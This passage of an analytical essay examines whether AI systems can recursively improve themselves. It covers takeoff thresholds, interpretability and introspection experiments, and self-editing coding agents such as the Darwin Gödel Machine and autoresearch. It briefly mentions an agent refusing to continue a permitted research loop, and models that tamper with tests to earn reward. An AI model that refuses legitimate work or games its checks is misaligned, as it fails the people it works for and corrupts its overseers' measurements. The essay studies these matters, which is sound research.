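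On the other side, Hall argued that evolution also searches for new structures, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. People differ little from chimpanzees genetically, yet they have used technology to spread across the planet. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. Hall thought a difference in kind, such as a general ability to learn, was needed to explain such different results.

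He found the example of science most convincing. Individual scientists forget things, get stuck in their assumptions and die, but the scientific community can replace assumptions that fail and has no apparent limit on what it can learn. He argued that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like the whole community.

Hall therefore thought that the scientific community is universal, while the average person may be just below that level. He associated research scientists with an IQ of about 140. He suggested that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might only get a lot of work done, whereas one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself exponentially. He concluded that unlimited feedback would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that takeoff would be slower than some writers feared. He also expected the first human-level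 AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, which looks wrong now that AI agents write research code.

Hall's threshold is close to human parity, but the evidence for it is thin. The success of science so far doesn't rule out a limit that it hasn't yet reached. The IQ figure of 140 rests on a rough link between test scores and occupations, and Hall acknowledged that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. If a community can be universal when its members are not, the threshold also depends on how many members it has and how they work together. Even a system that fell short of universality might improve itself enormously before it stalled.

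### Where a threshold might lie

Yampolskiy also guessed that the minimum intelligence for recursive self-improvement is about human level, because people associate that level with general intelligence, though he didn't rule out something lower. He was equally worried that human level might not be enough. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and perhaps no system is intelligent enough to understand itself. The intelligence needed to understand a system might grow faster than the system's complexity, so a system could lose its self-understanding as it improved. He called this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have lifted himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

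He makes a related argument that a complete model of a system would fill all the system's memory and leave no room for the results. Adding memory wouldn't help, because the model would have to include the added memory. This argument applies to a system that must simulate every detail of itself, including the simulation. An engineer who wants to change one component rarely needs such a complete model.

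Yampolskiy offers a short proof that a program can't intentionally make anything more capable than itself. If it could build a successor that solved some problem, it could already solve the problem by building the successor and running it. The claim is true if "capable" means able to succeed eventually. But if a program takes a year to build a successor that then solves each new problem in a second, the successor is a large improvement in speed.

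Yampolskiy reports a result by the computer scientist Matthew Mahoney that limits the algorithmic complexity of self-improving programs. A program's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that can generate it. In a series of self-improving programs, the complexity of the nth grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Roughly, this is because anyone with the first program and the number n can regenerate the nth program by running the series, and writing n down takes only about log n digits. A closed system therefore gains very little new information by rewriting itself.

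The logarithmic limit is consistent with von Neumann's claim that machines above the critical size can build more complicated ones. He meant complication in what a machine can do, and a short program can do very difficult things. The rules of chess, for instance, fit on a page but determine perfect play. AI systems also take in data and the results of experiments, so they are not closed systems. In any case, the limit would apply to a superhuman system as much as to a simple one.

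Von Neumann's machine also shows that a system can build a successor without having a complete description of itself. Its constructor could build a different machine from a description of that machine alone, and needed a description of itself only to reproduce.

A system that designs its successor needs some skill at finding improvements and recognising them. Zhang and colleagues assign the first task to a modifier and the second to an evaluator, but their theorems hold even when both are useless. Human researchers have improved AI designs many times, so human skill is evidently enough for at least some further progress. Nobody has shown that it is the minimum, and the minimum is probably lower for a scaffold, where tests are quick, than for a long training run.

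## Which parts of a present-day AI system can anyone understand?

Loosemore and Goertzel argued that an AI with its designers' abilities could understand whatever its designers understand. The designers of a present-day system understand a great deal about its code but very little about its weights.

| Part | What produced it | What people can predict about a change | How they check the change |
|---|---|---|---|
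| Low-level code | Engineers, often with AI tools | The results of the arithmetic almost exactly, the speed roughly | Compare its outputs with the old version's and time both |
| Architecture | Researchers | The cost in memory and computing accurately, the effect on ability poorly | Train small models with and without the change, then a larger one |
| Training pipeline | Researchers and engineers, using data from many sources | The average error in predicting text fairly well, particular abilities poorly | Train a model and run it on benchmarks |
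| Scaffold | Engineers and AI agents | What the new code does well, how the model responds to it less well | Run the new version on a set of tasks |
| Weights | An automatic training process | The effects of some small edits, otherwise very little | Test the edited model on tasks that should change and tasks that shouldn't |

Low-level code has the clearest standard of success. If an engineer rewrites the code that multiplies two tables of numbers, the new version should give the same answer as the old one, apart from tiny rounding differences. It is harder to tell from reading the code whether it will run faster, because the program spends much of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, but the engineer can test the speed in seconds.

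People can predict how much computation a change to a model's architecture will require much better than they can predict how much it will improve the model. In a standard transformer, an operation called attention compares each word with the words before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Anyone can work that out on paper, but no similar calculation shows whether a new kind of attention will make a model better at mathematics. Researchers train small models with and without it and hope that any difference also appears in a large one.

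The training pipeline combines fairly short programs with more text than anyone could read. Researchers can forecast how the average error in predicting text will fall as they add data and computing power, but they are much worse at forecasting which abilities the model will gain. A model trained with rewards may also earn them in a way nobody intended. For example, a model rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests might learn to tamper with the tests.

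An engineer who adds a calculator to a model's scaffold knows how the calculator works, but not how often the model will use it sensibly. Even telling the model to check its answer can make the answer worse. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which models without outside feedback failed to correct their own reasoning, and often did worse after revising it.

Much of the uncertainty about the other parts therefore comes from the weights. People can read the instruction, the training code or the architecture and still not know how it will affect the network's behavior.

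### People design the training process, not the weights

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training usually starts from random weights. A program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on a batch of examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers fully understand each of these steps, but they can carry them out without knowing what any particular weight does.

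The weakest point in the self-understanding argument is its assumption that some people understand the system's design. The designers understand the process that produces the weights, but most of the system's abilities depend on the weights themselves. An AI that matched its designers in every respect would know how to train a network like its own, but would be as unsure as they are about how that network works.

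A person can understand the whole training process without being able to predict its result, even though the code, the data and the random starting point determine the weights. Similarly, many people could learn a method for computing the digits of pi, but they would still have to run it to find the billionth digit. A researcher who wants to know how different training data would affect a model usually has to train the model again, whereas self-understanding was supposed to provide the answer without that experiment.

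The defender could also use "design" to mean only what people wrote, but would then have to give up the claim that the AI could work out how its design produces its abilities.

None of this shows that the weights are impossible to understand. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, may widen as models grow. An AI at human parity could work on the problem too, since interpretability is a kind of AI research, and it would start with what human researchers had already found.

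### What interpretability can explain

At any moment, the activity in one layer of a network is a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in the space that each correspond to one concept, and call them features. One tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights by mid-2024. A dictionary of features is useful, but it doesn't explain how the features work together to solve a problem.

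Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and every layer reads the vector and adds to it. The researchers measured how a small change to this vector in a middle layer typically affects what the model outputs, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer they computed a matrix:

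`J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)`

Here h is the vector in the chosen layer, and h_final is the vector in the last layer at the same or a later position. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying h by J estimates the usual effect of h on the last layer, and the model's output step then turns the result into a ranked list of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens, because a matrix of such derivatives is called a Jacobian. Averaging over many prompts separates concepts the model is generally disposed to mention from words it happens to be about to produce.

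The researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

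This is a modest form of the knowledge that self-understanding requires. The researchers changed something inside the network and correctly predicted the effect more often than not, but the change only affected which fact the model used and didn't make it reason any better.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the readable directions matter more than the rest of the vector. They recorded the vectors for various concepts and split each one into a part made from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance, a measure of how much the numbers vary. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped in only the lens part of a different item's vector, that item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped in only the remainder, scaled to the same size, the item reached the top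 five in 5%.

A small part of a model's activity can have a large effect on its output. About 25 lens directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity, so this method can't read most of that activity. The 10% figure is not the share of the model that researchers understand, because variance doesn't measure importance.

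Some of the model's skills depend on the unreadable part. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens, and altering the number directions did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. The model answered 46, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65. The network evidently uses line length in both tasks, but it appears in the lens only when the model has to report it or reason with it.

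Removing the strongest lens directions at every position barely reduced how well the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions, but the heaviest removal cut its accuracy on two-step reasoning nearly to zero.

Gurnee and colleagues describe several other limits. The lens has one direction per token, so a concept that takes two words, such as "prompt injection", shows up as two separate entries. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and the first third of the network yields almost nothing readable. The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to enter the readable part, and can't predict in general which tasks will need that part. Someone who wanted to improve the model's reasoning could use the lens to see which concepts the model was using, but would get little help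 choosing a better architecture or training data.

### Testing introspection

A model could perhaps learn about its own workings by introspection, which means accessing its internal states and reporting facts about them. Ordinary conversation can't show whether a model does this. It may correctly describe itself as a transformer because its training text contained that fact, and it may claim to have solved a sum by a plausible method that it didn't use.

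Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by injecting internal states into models and asking the models to report them. To obtain a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that an experimenter might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the bread vector to its activity while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model identified the injected thought correctly and reported detecting it before it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

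Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words and tried injecting at different layers and strengths. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best among the Claude models tested.

The injected vector might simply have made the model more likely to answer "yes", so Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no". It did not answer "yes" more often. The vector might also have inclined the model to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to do so. Lindsey tested this with a variant of the prompt that let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded at a similar rate, in 18% of 50 trials.

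Other results show that the ability is fragile. Random vectors worked in only 9 of 100 trials, even though Lindsey made them considerably stronger. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Models that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as assistants showed no net ability. Even in successful trials, the experiment supported only the model's report of an injection and its name for the concept. If a model added that the thought felt "overly intense", it might have made that up.

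Later experiments reproduced the basic result and looked for its mechanism. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models with publicly available weights detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives. They traced the detection to two stages, in which features in the layers soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and then suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "no". In a summary of the work, Macar reports that models lack the ability before assistant training and develop it during that training. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also finds a small circuit of attention components behind these reports in three families of models.

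A circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance may not reveal which one occurred. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiments on large open models and found that the models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify it. This suggests that at least some of the ability is only general anomaly detection, which would be of limited use to an AI trying to redesign itself.

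When Gurnee and colleagues injected single Jacobian lens directions into a model, it reported the concept in most trials. The model rarely reported the concept when they injected the part of its vector that lay outside the lens directions, even at several times the strength. The results also suggest that introspection of this kind would give a model little access to most of its own processing, such as the computation that keeps its lines the same length.

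Injection experiments also concern what the network is doing at one moment. To redesign the network, an AI would need to understand how the weights produce that activity and which changes would make the network more useful. Even if a model could always report that it was thinking of a spider, it might not be able to explain how it got from "spins webs" to "spider".

### Does a model have better access to itself than another model has?

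If a model could learn things about itself that no outsider could, an AI would have an advantage over human researchers as soon as it began to study its own design. Researchers usually test for this by training two models on the same information about one of them and seeing which predicts or explains that model better. If another model could learn the same things, a different AI or a person with good tools could also do the work.

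In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. They took features from Llama, inserted each one into an explainer model as if it were a word in the prompt, and trained the explainer to describe the text that activates the feature. For features left out of the training, another model then compared the explainer's descriptions with existing ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

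Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.1 at describing its own features before it was trained for the task and 76.2 afterward. The unrelated model Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 with the same training, and a Llama model nearly nine times as large scored 63.9. A model seems to have an advantage in explaining itself that greater size doesn't overcome.

But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did just as well, scoring 77.0 and 77.1. The large Llama model's score also rose to 74.1 after the researchers taught it to translate the smaller model's vectors into its own format. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from a similar internal format. The advantage over dissimilar models was larger on a harder test, in which the explainers described the network's whole activity instead of single features. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 and one of its close relatives 49.3, compared with 33.8 for the large model with the translation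 step and 21.1 for Qwen3-8B.

Li and colleagues also found an advantage for self-explanation when models predicted the effect of replacing part of the internal activity or removing part of the input. Predicting the effect of an internal change is close to what self-understanding requires. But the training answers came from existing interpretability methods, so the models learned to reproduce explanations researchers could already generate. This might save a lot of work, but it doesn't show that a model can discover a new kind of explanation by examining itself.

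*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no evidence that two language models, once trained, could predict their own behaviour better than the other could. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained to judge claims about how they would behave if their prompt were different, and to judge the same kind of claim about the other model. Training improved their predictions of their own behaviour a lot, but a model trained on the other's data predicted the other just as well as the other predicted itself.

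*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds the opposite with a different test. Models answered questions and explained their answers, and other models used the explanations to predict what the first models would do in related cases. In every family of models tested, the predictions were better with a model's own explanation than with one from an outside model that had given the same answer, even when the outside model was stronger. This is reasonable evidence that the explanations contain something specific to the model, but that could include habits of wording or judgement that affect both its explanations and its later answers. A model could produce such explanations without observing its internal activity.

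These results may be compatible. An outsider can learn how a model behaves from enough examples, while reading its internal vectors is easier for a model that uses a similar format. In some tasks a model does seem to have an advantage in understanding itself, but a closely related model can often have the same advantage. This may not matter much for self-improvement, because an AI with access to its weights could study a copy of itself with the same tools it would use on any other network.

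### Improving a model without understanding its weights

Researchers can improve a model by trial and error without being able to explain its weights, just as someone can build racing engines without knowing quantum physics. An AI as good as those researchers could do the same. This is probably the best reply to the objection that nobody understands the weights.

But progress by trial and error depends on experiments, the computing power to run them, and tests that can distinguish better systems from worse ones. Each of these can be expensive.

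In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) describes a programmer who expects a new version of a chess program to be 1% better than the old one. To confirm this, the programmer has to run more than 10,000 games between the two versions, which takes about a day on a home computer. In Turchin's example, the new version wins 5,050 games and loses 4,950.

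Even that result would be weak evidence. If two equally good programs played 10,000 games with no draws, the number of wins for either one would typically differ from 5,000 by about 50. A given program would win 5,050 or more about one time in six by luck. A common standard is to require a difference twice the typical variation, and at the same winning rate the programmer would need about 40,000 games to reach it. The number of games needed is proportional to the inverse square of the advantage, so an improvement half as large takes four times as many games to confirm. If improvements get smaller as a system gets better, each one therefore takes more testing to detect.

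The two chess programs already exist when the match begins, whereas each test of a new training method requires training a new model. Two runs of the same method with different random starting weights also give slightly different results, so researchers may need several runs to confirm a small gain. Suppose a laboratory can do 100 training runs a month and its AI researchers propose 10,000 changes. It can test at most one in a hundred, so better predictions about which changes will work would be very valuable.

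Partial understanding sometimes provides such a prediction. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with the concepts it is disposed to mention, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. They interrupted unfinished tasks with a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it on answers that discussed honesty and other principles. They never trained it on honest behaviour in the tasks themselves.

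They then tested it on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the directions for the ethical concepts that the training had added, the score rose to 0.22. The researchers had used a theory about the network's internal activity to come up with the change to the training pipeline, and had correctly predicted that it would reduce dishonesty. They still had to train the model to see how large the effect was, and honesty may be easier to influence this way than research skill.

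Tests can also miss important differences. Turchin describes one AI that solves ten problems out of ten at a difficulty of 100, and another that solves nine out of ten at a difficulty of 110 but fails badly on the tenth. Their average performance is about the same, but the first would make a better driver and the second might make a better scientist. Finding rare failures can take thousands or millions of trials. Turchin argues that the testing needed to find hidden faults grows exponentially with a system's complexity, because the number of possible internal states does. This seems too pessimistic about progress, since developers already release systems after testing only a minute fraction of their possible states. But Turchin argues that without such testing, faults accumulate, and a fault in an AI that does research might affect every system it helps to build.

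Good tests may also become harder to find as AI improves. People have usually measured AI on problems whose difficulty they already knew, and Turchin points out that a system beyond human ability would need new problems. Competition between two copies of a game-playing program can measure their progress because the rules determine who wins. Two AI researchers could compete to build the better model, but someone would still have to decide what counts as better, and it might take years to judge an idea about the long-term direction of research.

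## Which parts of AI systems have AI systems already improved?

AI systems have improved scaffolds, training code and low-level code, and in a few experiments they have devised better ways to train other models. They mostly tried many changes and kept the ones that scored well on a test people had chosen. This takes much less self-understanding than Loosemore and Goertzel thought necessary.

### Scaffolds

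Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The first version consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The researchers ran 80 rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
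2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more.

The agent could change its tools, its instructions and the way it organised its work, but not the language model or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

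The agents were scored on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an AI is given a real open-source program and a bug report, and tests check whether it has fixed the bug. The first agent solved 20.0% of these tasks and the best later one solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. For example, later agents could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, or make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

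A search like this tends to overstate its gains, because it picks the highest of many noisy scores. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used to select it, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both.

The changes did help in some settings that hadn't guided the search. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original agent's 20.0%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%, so how much a scaffold helps depends heavily on the model.

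Chalmers considered the worry that a search by small improvements might get stuck at a design that no small change makes better. The archive is a practical way to address this, because it keeps lower-scoring agents available to build on. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a search that always built on the current leader would probably have abandoned them. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a greedy version of the search, which favours whatever looks best at the moment, reached only 39.7%.

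Zhang, Hu and colleagues left open whether their system would have kept improving in a longer run. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive, and the fixed language model limited what any scaffold could achieve. They also said that such models did not yet match skilled experts at reasoning. Useful self-modification therefore began before AI reached human level, at least for scaffolds. It remains a separate question whether exponential self-improvement, which Hall had associated with the ability of a research scientist, requires a more capable system.

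At about the same time, another group developed a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which edits its whole codebase. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds, and among other things it wrote itself a better editor and a tool for finding named items in code.

Later work has mostly changed how the search chooses what to try. The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects agents by the performance of all their descendants as well as their own (*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, 2026), since an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues let an agent compare its attempts at several tasks, or study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task, before editing itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes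 another system, Live-SWE-Agent, that builds new tools for itself while working on a problem.

The scores have kept rising. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports a score of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 78.3% on 60 tasks for a later system that used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But these systems used different language models, and a better model can raise the score without any change to the scaffold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that models went from low single digits to near the maximum on SWE-bench within two years. A comparison of self-editing methods would have to give each method the same model and the same limit on computing.

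### Low-level code and training code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each new version with an automatic evaluator, and builds on the better ones. People write the evaluator and choose which code AlphaEvolve can edit. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, and that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving is much smaller because the routine is only a small part of a training run. Since AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, this is a real but very weak feedback loop.

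Anthropic gives each of its new models the same coding exercise. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the program, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

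Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. It also doesn't show that Claude is 13 times as good as a person, since the human figure is the time needed to reach a fourfold speed-up, and someone with several weeks might get much further. Comparing the two Claude models is more informative, because the task stayed the same. But Mythos Preview is a newer model that Anthropic trained, and it didn't reach 52 by editing itself over many rounds.

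In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, published *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a program in which an AI agent changes how a small model learns as well as how fast its code runs. The agent follows plain-English instructions written by a person. It edits the file that contains the model's architecture and training procedure, but it must not edit the file that prepares the data and measures the result. After each change, the agent trains a model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't trained on. It can run about 100 of these experiments overnight.

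Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy recorded the gain in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks how long it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The agent's changes cut that time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. The agent found them all on a 12-layer model, and they also worked on one with 24 layers. According to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), the changes included adjustments to attention, the starting values of the weights and the settings of the algorithm that updates the weights.

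People had made larger gains on the same measure shortly before. The table in *nanochat* shows the time falling from 3.04 hours to 2.02 between 29 January and 4 March 2026. Most of that came from switching to a different collection of training text, which a contributor had recommended. The switch cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy had tried other collections many times without success. An agent running the published version of autoresearch couldn't have made this change, because it isn't allowed to edit the file that prepares the data.

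Karpathy trained the leaderboard's 2.02-hour model seven times with identical settings. The average score on a set of 22 tests was just above GPT-2's, but three of the seven models scored lower than GPT-2. An agent that judged each change by one such score would often keep useless changes and discard good ones. The error in predicting text varies less from run to run, so it is a better guide for an automatic search.

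Some critics thought the agent was only doing what older software already does. In the Hacker News discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), one commenter argued that a standard method for tuning numerical settings would have found most of the changes much faster. Karpathy agreed that the agent tends towards something like tuning without more specific instructions. But he said that in a second round he had told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project for training small models quickly. The agent then wrote new architecture code, some of which helped, and the time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The criticism probably applies to most of the first round but not to the method in general, because tuning software can't read another project and write new code from it.

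In the second round, a person did have to say where to look. Prime Intellect found a similar reliance on people in about 10,000 runs on a related competition, in which the model, its architecture and its data were fixed. Its agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed records set by people to keep improving. One agent, Claude Opus, repeatedly stopped and refused to continue the loop. Another, OpenAI's Codex, never stopped but could spend hours on the same few settings.

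Frontier training code is also far larger than the 630 lines that Karpathy's agent worked on. In a post that Kahn quotes, Karpathy wrote that extending the method to frontier code was "just engineering". He expected laboratories to have many agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas at larger scales. The changes worked at 24 layers, which gives this some support, though the step up to 24 layers is small compared with the remaining gap to a frontier model.

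### Weights

AI systems have mostly changed weights indirectly, by changing the training data, rewards or method. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe a system called GENOME that changes weights directly, by breeding and selecting small sets of additional weights. This kind of search doesn't require understanding what any of the weights do.

A program can also improve by training on its own behaviour. By 2017, programs trained by playing against themselves had surpassed people at chess and Go. Language models later began to generate and grade their own training text, but they had no standard for grading as reliable as the rules of chess. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks on answers now often provide one.

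In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on a training method. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem developers may face if they have to train systems whose work they can't fully check. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

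The score measured how much of a gap the agents could close. At the bottom of the gap is the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and at the top is that of the strong model when it trains on correct answers:

`share recovered = (result − bottom) / (top − bottom)`

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

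Two people working ordinary hours for a week would have put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. That weakens the comparison of skill but not the practical result, because a company can run many agents at once. A more serious limitation is that the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents solved the experiment's problem very well, but part of their solution may have depended on the particular models and data used.

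### Why many loops stall

A loop with no outside test relies on the model to judge its own work. An early example was Self-Refine (2023), in which a language model criticises its answer, rewrites it and repeats. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that the improvement levelled off after a few rounds. They also cite a 2024 study in which models often failed to correct an error even after being shown where it was, and later work in which a mistaken review reinforced the model's original mistake.

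Even a low error rate matters a lot when most changes don't help. Karpathy's agent tried 700 changes and found 20 improvements. Suppose the other 680 were useless or harmful, and a model had to judge all 700 by reading them, with 90% accuracy. It would keep 18 of the good changes and 68 of the bad ones. If the bad changes did any real damage, the system could easily get worse. At 99.9% accuracy, it would keep nearly all the good changes and probably no more than one or two bad ones. Running an experiment is usually a much better way to get that accuracy than asking the model.

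Training on a model's own output can cause a different kind of decline, which researchers call model collapse. Each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous generation's text, so rare material can drop out. If a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand and the next model trains on a thousand sentences, the fact has a 37% chance of being missing from them. Later models can't recover it from that text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite a 2024 result that even a very small proportion of model-generated text can prevent a model from benefiting from more data. They add that a system with perfect knowledge of itself would face the same problem, because the information is missing from the data.

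Those findings don't apply well to loops that filter the model's output. If a program checks a thousand attempted proofs and the model trains only on the valid ones, the checker adds new information about which attempts were right. The model may still lose variety, and it can't learn from problems it never solves, but this training has an outside source of correction that Self-Refine lacked. Such outside tests, together with agents that can run code, see what went wrong and continue for hours, are probably the most important change since the early experiments.

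Such tests exist for only some kinds of work. Karpathy claimed that a swarm of agents could optimise any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a substitute that is quicker to evaluate. The substitute must also be a good guide to the original measure. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a five-minute training run might favour a change that speeds up early learning but makes the finished model worse. Detecting this requires a longer run. For decisions about which line of research to pursue, there may be no substitute at all.

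Some researchers have tried to improve the evaluator along with the system it evaluates. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a coding agent evolves together with a reviewer agent, which gives it an extra signal before the full Polyglot evaluation. This might make the search more efficient, since a good reviewer could reject poor candidates without running the full evaluation. The benchmark is still needed to check whether the reviewer is any good.

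Even with a perfect test, a loop can run out of useful things to try. A scaffold can only use abilities its language model has, and a search through settings eventually finds the best ones available. Human researchers get past these limits with a new dataset, a new architecture or a better model. In experiments so far, people have usually had to supply these or point the agent towards them.

### Improving the ability to improve

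An AI can speed up a training program without getting better at making the next improvement. In Anthropic's exercise, for example, Claude helps to train a small model that does not replace Claude. In autoresearch, as Kahn notes, the agent tunes a different and much less capable model. The agent in the published version doesn't improve its own instructions either, though Karpathy suggests that people could revise them to find the ones that lead to the fastest research.

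The Darwin Gödel Machine is a stronger example of a system improving its ability to improve, because each new agent can become the one that makes the next change. To test whether this mattered, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran one version that kept the archive but had the original agent make every modification. The agents that solved the tasks could still accumulate improvements, but the agent modifying them never got better. This version's scores rose in the early rounds, then the gains quickly tapered off. The full system kept improving and finished with higher scores on both benchmarks.

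This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that a system became better at improving itself. Later agents got more out of the same number of rounds than the original agent would have, which satisfies part of the test for recursive gain in *From Grind to Grasp*. This result isn't evidence of acceleration, because the full system could beat the comparison even if each round brought a smaller gain than the one before.

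The result also depends on the choice of task. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine improves recursively only to the extent that skill at coding tasks matches skill at self-modification. The two skills are close because an agent modifies itself by writing code. An agent that wrote poetry or diagnosed illnesses could become much better at its task without becoming any better at editing itself.

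*Hyperagents* puts the agent that does the task and the agent that modifies it into one program, and lets the system edit both. The system can change how it generates future changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could do only by becoming a better coder. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in several domains. The approach comes closer to what Yampolskiy meant by a system that replaces its own method of improvement, although it still needs an outside measure to determine which versions are better.

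None of these scaffold experiments retrains the underlying language model, which is the part that matters most. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts and produce a new model, but they left this for future work because training one takes so much computing power. Including this step in the loop could raise the limit that a fixed model places on the scaffold. So far that limit has risen mainly because companies have trained better models, with people still choosing the direction of the research.

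## What would AI add if human designers already understand the system?

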